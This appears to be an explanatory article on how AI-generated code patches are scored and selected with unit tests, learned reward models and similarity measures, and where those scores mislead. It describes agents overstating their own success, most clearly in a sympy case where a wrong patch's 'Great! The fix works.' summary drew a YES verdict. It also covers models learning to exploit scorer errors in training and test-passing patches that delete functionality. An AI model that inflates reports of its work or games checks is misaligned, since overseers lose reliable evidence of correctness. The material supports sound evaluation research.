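# Selecting AI-written code patches with unit tests, learned reward models and similarity scores, and where these scores mislead

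## What does it mean to select a patch, and what would make it correct?

Given a codebase and a description of a problem in it, a language model can propose a change to the code, called a patch. If the model is run several times on the same problem, it usually produces several different patches, and only some of them work. A *scorer* (many papers say *verifier*) is any procedure that gives each patch a score, so that a system can submit the highest-scoring one or reward the model for writing it.

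Researchers use three main kinds of scorer. Unit tests run the patched code and check the results. Learned reward models estimate the chance that the patch is correct from its text, and often from the record of how the AI wrote it, without running any code. Similarity scores compare the text of the patch with one that human developers wrote. All three produce a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for correctness, which nobody can observe directly.

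### Issues, patches and tests

Developers keep a software project's files and their history in a *repository*. Users report bugs and request features by writing *issues* in ordinary language. To address an issue, a developer writes a *patch*, a change to the code recorded as lines to remove and lines to add. On GitHub, a site for hosting code, the developer submits the patch as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge into the repository. The change that human developers merged for an issue is its *reference patch* (many papers call it the "gold" or "oracle" patch). A change that a model proposes for the same issue is a *candidate patch*.

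For example, a web service may use a rate limiter to block clients that send too many requests. A function compares a client's request count with a limit, both integers, and returns True when the service should block the client. A user reports that the service lets a request through when the client's count reaches the limit, though it should block it. The faulty line is `return count > limit`, and the developers' fix is `return count >= limit`. A model proposes two candidate patches, A (`return count > limit - 1`) and B (`return count == limit`). With a limit of 5, the four versions behave as follows:

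| Version | Line | count = 4 | count = 5 | count = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | `count > limit` | allow | allow | block |
| Reference patch | `count >= limit` | allow | block | block |
| Candidate A | `count > limit - 1` | allow | block | block |
| Candidate B | `count == limit` | allow | block | allow |

Candidate A is correct, although it is written differently, because an integer exceeds limit − 1 exactly when it is at least the limit. With fractional counts, the two conditions would differ, for instance at 4.5. Candidate B is wrong because it blocks the client at 5 but lets it through at 6. A client could reach 6 if, for example, an operator lowered the limit below the client's current count. B therefore fixes the case in the issue but breaks one that the faulty code handled correctly.

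A *unit test* is a short program that calls one piece of the software with chosen inputs and checks the result. A *reproduction test* fails on the faulty code and should pass on the fixed code. Here it might call the function with a count of 5 and a limit of 5 and check that it returns True. A *regression test* passed before the change and should still pass after it. For example, it might check that the function returns False for a count of 2. A test covers only the inputs its author thought to include.

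### How SWE-bench Verified decides that a task is resolved

Much of the evidence about scorers comes from *SWE-bench* and its descendants. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They split each pull request by file path into a test patch, containing the edits to test files, and a reference patch, containing everything else. They then ran the tests with and without the reference patch and kept only tasks on which at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the reference patch, because a model could hardly guess its name. That left 2,294 tasks. The codebases average 438,000 lines, and the reference patches add or remove an average of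 about 33 lines.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks for vague issue descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was excluded if any of them found a serious problem.

Grading works the same way in both versions. The model receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The evaluator applies the candidate patch and runs two sets of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed before the reference patch and passed after it, so they serve as reproduction tests. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after, so they serve as regression tests. Together these are the *hidden tests*, and the task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. A partial fix, a fix that breaks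 something else and a failure to produce any valid patch all count as the same failure, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes.

The hidden tests are usually a small part of the project's test suite. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. Some candidates therefore count as resolved even though they break a feature whose tests are in another file.

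### Choosing one candidate out of K

Suppose a model has produced K candidates for each task. A scorer gives each candidate a number, the system submits the one with the highest number, and the hidden tests then decide. *Best@K* is the share of tasks resolved in this way. *Pass@K* is the share of tasks on which at least one of the K candidates is resolved. If y is 1 for a candidate that passes the hidden tests and 0 for one that fails, then:

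- Pass@K = the average over tasks of the largest y among the K candidates
- Best@K = the average over tasks of the y that belongs to the top-scoring candidate

No selector can beat Pass@K, because the remaining tasks have no correct candidate to select. The natural floor is a random pick, which on average gives the candidates' mean success rate. For example, in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), with 16 candidates per task from the open model Qwen3-32B, a random pick resolved 22.6% of SWE-bench Verified and a perfect selector would have resolved 51.4%. With candidates from a stronger coding model, the figures were 39.6% and 65.6%. A Best@16 of 45% would be a good result on the weaker model's candidates but a modest one on the stronger model's. A Best@K figure is therefore little evidence of a scorer's quality unless its floor and ceiling are also reported.

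How much selection can improve results varies. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew 26 candidates per task from a model that resolved 34.4% of the tasks in one attempt. At least one candidate passed on 64.4% of the tasks (Pass@26), and the best scorer's pick passed on 51.0% (Best@26). On the remaining 13.4%, the pool contained a passing patch but the scorer chose a failing one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used stronger models and a smaller pool, with one candidate each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The average candidate resolved 76.1% of tasks and the scorer's picks resolved 78.2%, while a perfect scorer would have reached 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 alone resolved 76.8%, so selection gained 1.4 points over always submitting its patch, or seven tasks out of 500.

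Pass@K measures what the candidate pool contains, because computing it requires the hidden-test results, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. It is sometimes called "oracle best-of-K", which makes it sound like a selection method. The paper's experiments generate eight candidates per task once and give every selector the same stored set, without the hidden-test results. This makes the comparison clean, because any difference in Best@K comes from the selection.

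Best@K depends only on which candidate ranks first. Often a system must also accept or reject each patch separately, and the scorer can then approve a wrong patch (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold, and Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* that even a perfect ranking does not guarantee good verdicts, since the right threshold can differ from one bug to the next. Their filter compared how a program ran before and after a patch. On 139 patches from earlier repair tools, it rejected none of the correct patches and 56.3% of the incorrect ones, a false acceptance rate of 43.7%. They thought it worth losing some correct patches to reduce false acceptances, because a developer must check by hand every patch the filter accepts.

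### Selecting at run time and rewarding in training

A system can use the same score to select patches at run time or to train the model. At run time, the model is fixed and the system only uses the score to choose which existing candidate to submit, so a mistake leads to one bad submission on one issue. In reinforcement learning, the system uses the score to adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, and the model can learn to exploit a mistake that the scorer makes consistently.

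One milder way to use a check for success in training is to choose which attempts a model learns from, without using a reward. For example, Jain and colleagues ran an existing model on their training tasks, kept 3,321 successful attempts and trained their own model to imitate them.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey since extended to 242 papers, treats patch selection as one phase of resolving an issue. It notes that the learned scorers built for selection can also supply rewards in training. This second use has become common. Of the 39 representative models in the survey released between February 2025 and May 2026, 24 used reinforcement learning.

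The two uses also differ in which tests are available. The trainer can run the tests that come with a training task. A selector working on a benchmark cannot use the hidden tests, and for a new issue in a live project such tests do not exist yet, because nobody has written the pull request that would contain them.

### Four things that "correct" can mean

Discussions of patch quality often run together four things:

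- what the author of the issue wanted
- how the reference patch behaves
- what the hidden tests check
- what a scorer reports

In the rate-limiter example, the user wants blocking at the limit and above, although the issue mentions only reaching the limit. The reference patch happens to do what the user wants. Hidden tests would check only some counts, and a scorer would output a number. On real issues, the user's intent, the reference patch, the tests and the score can all disagree.

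The hidden tests can check for something other than what the person who filed the issue wanted. OpenAI gives an example from the original SWE-bench, before the screening. A user of the scikit-learn library reported that an option called `copy` had no effect. In the pull request discussion, which the model never sees, the developers decided to warn users that the option was unused and would be removed in a later version. The test requires the exact wording of that warning. A patch that made the option work would fail, though it is arguably what the user asked for.

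The hidden tests can also miss a difference between a candidate and the reference patch. Wang and colleagues describe an issue in sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, where creating the two-dimensional point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. A candidate from a tool called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. It passed the hidden tests, but it also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary, which the reference patch still rejects. Wang and colleagues exposed this by *differential testing*, running two patches on the same inputs to find where their behaviour differs.

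However, a patch that differs from the reference patch is not always wrong. An issue often leaves details open, and developers can settle them in more than one reasonable way. Wang and colleagues inspected divergent patches by hand and could call only a minority of them certainly incorrect.

Even before coding models, program patches could pass tests without being correct. In the 2010s, research on *automated program repair* produced tools such as GenProg, which took a faulty program and a set of tests with at least one failure, and tried small edits until every test passed. Researchers came to call a patch *plausible* if it passes all the tests, and Xiong and colleagues reserved *correct* for a patch that "fixes and only fixes the bug". GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility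 and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for 2 of the defects.

Part of the trouble was that some acceptance tests checked only whether the program exited without an error code and ignored its output. Even among the 110 patches that did pass properly, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. Removing the functionality that fails is often enough to pass a test for that failure. When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on those defects, it produced no patches.

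In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) took 998 buggy versions of small student programs, each with two independently written test suites. They let the repair tools use one suite and judged the patches with the other. The patches *overfitted*, meaning that they passed the tests used to build them but often broke behaviour those tests did not cover. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own code against a given suite. Suites with better coverage led to better patches. The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact rates may not carry over to large projects.

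Those tools searched directly for patches that passed the same tests used to evaluate them. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, which prevents this, but a weak hidden test can still pass a bad patch. Program repair researchers responded to the problem by inspecting patches by hand, though they seldom do so on the newer benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed evaluate complete systems entirely by running code. The reasons are practical, since a benchmark has hundreds of tasks and a patch that adds a feature may run to 180 lines. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) is typical in counting a solution as correct when the patch applies and all the relevant tests pass.

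Most papers treat the hidden tests as the truth, so their experiments can only show whether a scorer agrees with those tests. Any flaws in the tests can therefore make the error counts wrong. For example, if a scorer rejected the incorrect CodeStory patch for sympy, the experiment would record a false rejection because the patch passes the hidden tests.

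## How do unit tests choose among candidate patches?

A selector cannot use the hidden tests, so it needs other tests. The project's existing tests can serve as regression tests, but the faulty code already passes them, so they cannot show that a patch fixes the issue. Jiang and colleagues point out that an issue may not come with a test that triggers the bug. A model therefore writes reproduction tests from the issue's text, and the selector ranks the candidates by their results on both kinds of test.

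### The procedure, step by step

*R2E-Gym* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) describe this procedure in detail. For *SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B by rewarding it for patches that resembled the reference patch. They then selected among its patches with a fixed sequence of steps called Agentless Mini.

The selector first runs the project's existing tests on the unmodified code and keeps those that pass. A few of these may pass only because of the bug. In the rate-limiter example, an old test might check that the function lets a client through at exactly the limit, and every correct patch would fail it. Agentless Mini therefore has an optional step in which a model removes tests that a correct patch should fail.

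Next, the selector in both systems runs every candidate on the remaining regression tests and keeps only the ones that break the fewest tests. Some candidates therefore go through even if they all break something. A patch that changes nothing would also go through, since the unmodified code passes all these tests by construction.

A model then writes the reproduction tests. In Agentless Mini, it does this using a relevant test file from the project as a guide. Each test must print "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is gone. The selector runs each test on the unmodified code and discards it unless it prints "Issue reproduced". A vote among the generated tests decides which ones to keep. Jain and colleagues instead trained a separate *testing agent*, a model that can explore the repository and run code before writing tests. They trained it on 2,203 records of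 Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the same job, and it produces a script of ten tests meant to cover different inputs and corner cases.

Finally, the selector runs every surviving candidate on every generated test and counts the passes. The score in R2E-Gym for candidate k is:

- the number of generated tests that k passes, if no other candidate has a higher regression score
- 0 otherwise

For example, suppose three candidates pass 40, 40 and 39 regression tests, and 6, 8 and 10 generated tests. Their scores are 6, 8 and 0, so the selector submits the second. The third scores 0 because of one regression test. That penalty is harsh if the test checks for the faulty behaviour, since a correct patch would fail it.

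The number of tests passed out of ten can take only eleven values, so ties for the top score are common when there are dozens of candidates. R2E-Gym's full system breaks these ties with a learned verifier. Agentless Mini uses the number of candidates that agree with each other, a rule it adapted from an earlier method called CodeT.

### Scoring the two rate-limiter patches

In the rate-limiter example, candidate A (`count > limit - 1`) is correct, and candidate B (`count == limit`) wrongly blocks only at exactly the limit. Suppose the project's only regression test checks that the function allows a count of 2 with a limit of 5. Both candidates pass it, so the generated tests have to decide. A model might write any of these three:

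| Test | Count | Limit | Expected | Faulty code | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | block | fails | passes | passes |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | block | passes | passes | fails |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | allow | fails | fails | passes |

With test 1 alone, A and B tie at one pass each, so the selector can't choose between them. Adding test 2 puts A ahead by two passes to one. If the model writes test 3 instead of test 2, B wins by two to one and the selector submits the wrong patch. Test 3 is a *toxic test*, which passes a wrong patch and fails a correct one. With all three tests, A and B tie at two passes each because test 3 cancels out test 2.

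A model could easily make the mistake in test 3, because the issue mentions only a client whose count reaches the limit. The model could conclude that the function should block only at that exact number. The same misreading leads to candidate B. When one model writes both the patches and the tests, the same misunderstanding can therefore produce a wrong patch and a wrong test that the patch passes.

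The column for the faulty code shows that filtering can also remove the wrong test. A selector that keeps only tests that fail on the unmodified code, as Agentless Mini does, would discard test 2, which identifies the correct patch, because the faulty code already blocks at 11 and so passes that test. It would keep test 3, which is toxic, because that test fails on the faulty code and so appears to reproduce the bug. R2E-Gym's formula counts every generated test, so it would keep both.

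### CodeT and Agentless

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the smaller problem of choosing among about 100 programs that a model wrote for a short exercise, without any tests from the exercise's author. The same model writes the tests, each with an input and an expected output. Nobody checks these tests, so some are wrong.

CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program is the only one in its group and passes four tests, so its group scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT submits a program from the first group, even though the other program passes more tests.

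CodeT assumes that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways, so two programs that behave identically are probably both right. One exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, asks for a function that checks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. One group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while another group of 30 programs that wrongly accepted a number equal to the threshold passed 226. A plain count of passes would have chosen the wrong group. CodeT chose the correct group, which scored 13,298 (61 × 218) against 6,780 (30 × 226).

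Multiplying the two counts can also favor the wrong group. Another exercise asked for an array sorted in a direction that depends on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole array and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three programs added only the first and last values, as the exercise intended, and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474. CodeT therefore chose the wrong group, while the number of tests passed alone would have picked the right one. With one of the weaker models, Chen and colleagues found 53 of the 164 exercises where the pool contained a correct program but the top group did not. They attributed a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous wording, missed corner cases and forgotten import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the exercise, which makes wrong programs and wrong tests likely to agree.

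Even so, CodeT improved results a good deal on simple exercises. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the strongest model tested, a random pick solved 47.0% of HumanEval and CodeT's pick solved 65.8%. Grouping programs by their outputs alone, without using the expected results in the tests, reached 55.1%. Ten tests per exercise were enough for half of CodeT's gain. On competition-level problems from the APPS benchmark, CodeT raised the share solved only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

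The quality of the tests mattered as well as their number. Chen and colleagues kept the same programs from a weaker model, InCoder, but replaced its tests with ones from code-davinci-002. This change alone raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 20.6% to 26.8%.

Newer papers still use CodeT as a baseline, including *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead uses the same agreement rule to find and discard invalid tests.

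Agentless (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used generated tests on issues in whole repositories. It follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of having the model choose what to do next. According to Wei and colleagues, it generates several reproduction tests for an issue, discards those that do not reproduce the bug on the original code, and picks a single test by majority vote. One test can only separate candidates that pass from those that fail, and if that test is toxic, no other reproduction test can offset its result.

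Agentless Mini keeps several tests and scores groups of patches as CodeT does, except that it squares the number of tests. A group of P patches that pass the same T tests scores P × T². Suppose a model produces 13 patches for the rate limiter, nine that behave like B and four that behave like A, and the selector has tests 1 and 2. CodeT's rule gives B's group 9 × 1 = 9 and A's group 4 × 2 = 8, so B's group wins even though its patches are wrong. With squaring, B's group still scores 9, but A's group scores 4 × 2² = 16 and wins. Squaring would not have changed the result of the sorting exercise, where the wrong group would still lead by 76,176 to 74,892. Agentless Mini picks one patch from the winning group by majority vote.

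### Sampling more patches and more tests

A selector can use more computing power by generating more patches or more tests. Wei and colleagues varied the number of each in turn on SWE-bench Verified.

With 30 tests per issue, the share of issues resolved rose from 33.6% with 20 patches to 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500. The last increase was only five issues out of 500, for more than three times as many patches. With 500 patches, adding tests raised the share from 38.8% to 41.0% at 20 tests, and going from 20 to 30 tests made no difference.

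The plateau in these curves could occur because extra patches rarely include the first correct one for an issue, or because the tests fail to pick out correct patches among the candidates. The curves can't distinguish these reasons because they record only whether the chosen patch was right. R2E-Gym's figures suggest that the second reason can matter a lot. Selecting by tests alone resolved 43.7% of issues, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt and a ceiling of 64.4%, so the tests recovered less than a third of the available improvement. The gain also levelled off quickly as Jain and colleagues added candidates.

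The computation required limits how many patches and tests can be used. Running 500 patches on 30 tests can mean 15,000 test runs for one issue, on top of the regression tests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical for projects whose code takes a lot of computation to run.

### Why many generated tests do not help

Jain and colleagues investigated why test-based selection stalled by comparing tests from their own testing agent, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Agentless 1.5 on a subset of SWE-bench Verified.

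They called a test *distinguishing* if the best result among the correct patches differs from the best result among the wrong ones. In practice this happens in two cases:

- at least one correct patch passes and every wrong patch fails
- at least one wrong patch passes and every correct patch fails

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing. In a script of ten tests, that leaves at most one.

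This measure is demanding because a test that catches twenty wrong patches but misses one counts as not distinguishing. Such a test still narrows the pool, but the selector could pick the wrong patch that remains unless another test tells it apart from the correct one. Larger pools make this harder, since each additional wrong patch might also pass.

Many of the tests had more basic faults. A large fraction passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Another large fraction failed even on the reference patch, mostly because the test code itself had bugs or raised exceptions. A test that crashes on every candidate adds nothing to any score, and a test that every candidate passes adds one point to all of them. Neither changes the ranking. A script can therefore contain ten tests and still have almost no influence on which patch wins. (Passing on the original code is not always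 a fault, as test 2 for the rate limiter shows.)

Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if it fits the second case in the list above. Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests. Even 10% can matter, because few tests distinguish the top candidates. If only two tests in a script of ten distinguish them and one of the two is toxic, the two cancel out and the candidates tie. The figure of under 20% for distinguishing tests includes toxic ones, because a test counts as distinguishing whenever its results differ between candidates, even if it favours an incorrect patch. The share of tests that favour the correct patch is therefore even smaller.

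The term "toxic test" comes from Chen and colleagues, who used it for a test that the exercise's official solution fails and at least one generated program passes. Some correct programs may still pass such a test, whereas Jain and colleagues call a test toxic only if every correct patch in the pool fails it. The two papers' rates of toxic tests are therefore not comparable.

### Testing a test suite on many patches at once

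Researchers have usually judged a generated reproduction test by whether it fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference patch. Test 1 for the rate limiter meets this standard but gives the same result for A and B. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the standard misses by running each generated suite on many other patches for the same issue.

A range of coding models wrote 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages, drawn from three newer benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE). A patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests and wrong otherwise. After near-duplicates were removed, the pool had an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. A coding system reads the issue and writes a test suite, which runs unchanged on the faulty code, the reference patch and every patch in the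 pool. The suite accepts a patch if all tests pass and rejects it if at least one test fails reliably. Crashes and timeouts count as neither.

Lu and colleagues report how often a system's suite reproduces the bug by the two-run standard, what share of wrong patches it rejects, and what share of correct patches it accepts. Their main measure, the *joint validation rate*, is the share of tasks on which the suite does all of this perfectly, with no error on any patch in the pool. These are the results for five of the systems, in per cent:

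| Model | Reproduces the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No errors on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3 | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.8 | 85.4 | 53.6 | 3.7 |

The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote an error-free test suite for 57 of the 619 tasks, or 9.21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.95% to 11.47%, so the success rate is low even at the upper end. Its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance.

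This number is not a success rate for choosing patches, because a suite has to classify more than 130 patches correctly, while a selector only has to rank one correct patch first. If a suite classified each patch correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would classify all 133 patches in a pool correctly only about 26% of the time. The tasks are also harder than average, because Lu and colleagues removed those on which a panel of test-writing systems consistently reproduced the bug.

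The acceptance and rejection rates are more informative for selection. Suppose a task has 45 correct and 89 wrong patches, and GPT-5.6 Sol's suite performs at its average rates. It would accept about 23 of the correct patches and at most 10 of the wrong ones. Choosing at random from the accepted patches instead of the whole pool would raise the chance of picking a correct patch from about a third to more than two thirds. However, these averages hide the tasks on which a suite rejects every correct patch, leaving the selector with no correct patch to submit.

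This improvement comes with many false rejections. On the DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 96.8% of the wrong patches but accepted only 34.3% of the correct ones. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the figures were 82.6% and 79.2%. Both rates are needed to judge a suite, since one that rejected every patch would have a perfect rejection rate. Part of the strictness comes from requiring a patch to pass every check. A single mistaken check can then reject a correct patch, while in a ranking by number of passes, as in R2E-Gym, it would lower the patch's score by one point.

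*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of the evidence, describes two other experiments that found similar problems. In one, a filter based on generated tests rejected four fifths of the patches that would have passed the benchmark, and only 47.8% of the patches it kept were correct. In the other, two models each wrote patches for 449 tasks. Of the first patches that passed the generated tests, 22% from one model and 33% from the other failed the hidden tests.

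Lu and colleagues examined one suite to see where such errors come from. The issue was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference patch, so it meets the usual standard. But across the pool, it rejected only 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but this test does not, so it accepts a patch that puts them in the wrong order. It also requires an error message when the setting is empty, which the official tests do not, so it rejects a patch that counts as correct.

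The issue does not mention the order of the addresses or what should happen when the setting is empty. The model had to guess at both, and its guesses differed from those of the developers who wrote the official tests. Another reasonable developer might have made the same choices as the model, so it is hard to call this a plain mistake. To limit such cases, Lu and colleagues had a language model screen the official tests, had people review the results, and dropped tasks whose tests were weak or tied to one implementation. The Caddy task passed this screening. Some of the errors they count against generated tests may therefore be disagreements about what the issue asked for.

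## How does a learned reward model judge a patch without running it?

Generated tests often leave several patches tied, and running the tests requires a working copy of the project and its dependencies. A learned verifier avoids both problems. It is a language model that gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, and ties are rare because the score can take almost any value in that range. However, the model can only infer from text whether the patch works.

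### Training a model to answer YES or NO

The standard method for repository issues comes from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects that do not appear in SWE-bench. Each task comes with tests and an environment to run them in. An *agent*, which is a model that works in many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands, attempts the tasks. Its work record contains every step, including the model's written thoughts and the output of each command.

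The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect many agent records, each ending in a patch.
2. Run the task's tests on each patch, and label the record YES if they pass and NO if they fail.
3. Fine-tune a language model to output the label when it receives the record.
4. For a new candidate, compute a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to YES and NO as its next word.

The score is:

- score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

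For example, if the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Dividing by the sum excludes the other words, so the scores for YES and NO always add up to 1.

Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on 2,636 records, half of them successful. Of the 1,318 successes, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 875 came from the agent whose patches the verifier would later rank, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. This agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt. With 16 candidates per task, the verifier's picks resolved 32.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 42.8%. The verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement.

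A verifier trained only on the records from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, barely better than a single attempt. A verifier trained the same way on both kinds of record reached about 27% with eight candidates. This is probably because different models work and fail in different ways, so a verifier trained only on Claude's mistakes may miss those of a weaker model.

The verifier's size also mattered. In a separate experiment with a more tightly scripted agent, results with a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four candidates, while results with a 32-billion-parameter verifier were still improving at eight.

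### The labels inherit the tests' errors

The recipe trains the verifier to predict whether a patch passes the tests. In the rate-limiter example, suppose the training task's tests check only that the function blocks a client at exactly the limit. The wrong patch `count == limit` passes, so it is labeled YES, and the verifier learns to score such patches highly. If a test requires a particular error message that the issue never mentions, correct patches without that message are labeled NO.

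The tests used to assign the labels vary in quality. For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues had a model write tests when a code change had no suitable ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling records by the fail-to-pass tests alone, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else could count as a success.

Shum and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong. They dropped tasks that no agent had solved, since these often have unfair tests or vague descriptions, and argue that a large and varied dataset lets the verifier learn well despite the remaining errors. This is plausible for random errors. But if tests regularly miss the same kind of fault, such as mishandling an unusual input, the verifier will learn to miss it too, even with more data. Evaluating the verifier against similar tests would not expose the problem, because those tests would also pass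 the faulty patches.

### The patch and the agent's account of it

Whether a patch is correct depends only on the patch and the code around it. Yet verifiers do better when they also receive the agent's record. Jain and colleagues followed the same recipe with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and 5,700 records. They then trained further versions with parts of the input missing and had each version choose among 26 candidates per task:

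| Input to the verifier | Accuracy of YES/NO verdicts | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The agent resolved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt. Selecting with the full input raised this by 8.4 points, while selecting from the patch alone raised it by only 3.2. Removing only the agent's thoughts from the input lowered Best@26 by 1.4 points.

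Much of the record's benefit may come from real evidence about the patch, such as the output of a script that reproduces the bug. Agents often write such a script and run it again after the fix. Its output stays in the record when the agent's thoughts are removed, which may be why the loss was small. The thoughts, however, include the agent's opinion of its own work, which can be wrong.

One case suggests that the agent's opinion of its own work can mislead the verifier. In a sympy issue, the code failed on permutations because it called a method they do not have. The agent replaced the call and ran its own checks, which printed success messages. It then reported that it had reproduced the issue, implemented a fix, handled the edge cases and kept the code compatible with earlier versions. The patch was wrong, but the verifier answered YES.

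Jain and colleagues measured which parts of this record received the most *attention*, the internal weights that control how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The list of achievements and a summary that began "Great! The fix works." had the highest average attention. This is a single case, and attention weights are only a rough guide to what caused an answer. Deleting the summary and checking whether the score falls would be a more direct test. The ablation shows only that the thoughts help overall, since the version trained without them did slightly worse.

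### Why equal selection gains can hide different verifiers

Shum and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team found that a verifier can select patches well and still fail as a reward in reinforcement learning. They trained two verifiers, A and B, on 20,000 records each. Selecting patches with A raised the share of issues resolved by 4.7 percentage points, and selecting with B raised it by 4.5. But when they used the verifiers' scores as rewards, the model trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

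Selection depends only on the top score, but training uses the scores of all the attempts, so errors further down the ranking matter too. For example, suppose two verifiers, X and Y, score the same five patches for one issue:

| Patch | Correct? | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

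Both verifiers select patch 1, which is correct, so their Best@5 is the same. Two other measures tell them apart.

*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The patches here form six pairs of one correct and one wrong patch. X orders all six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 1. Y scores patch 2 below patches 3 and 4, so it orders only four pairs correctly and its AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

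*Expected calibration error* measures how far the scores are from the actual rates of success. To calculate it, one sorts the patches into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of patches in it that are correct:

- expected calibration error = the sum over bins of (share of all patches in the bin) × |share correct in the bin − average score in the bin|

Shum and colleagues use ten bins, but this example needs only two, one for scores below 0.5 and one for scores above. The two patches in X's upper bin have an average score of 0.85 and both are correct, so the gap is 0.15. The three in its lower bin average 0.2 and none are correct, so the gap is 0.2. X's error is 2/5 × 0.15 + 3/5 × 0.2 = 0.18. Y's upper bin averages 0.8, but only one of its three patches is correct, and its lower bin averages 0.15, but one of its two patches is correct. Y's error is 0.42.

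Common reinforcement learning methods, including the one Shum and colleagues use, subtract the average score of all attempts at the same issue from each attempt's score. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Y's average is 0.54, so training with Y would make the wrong patches 3 and 4 more likely and the correct patch 2 less likely. X's average is 0.46, so training with X would make both correct patches more likely and all three wrong ones less likely.

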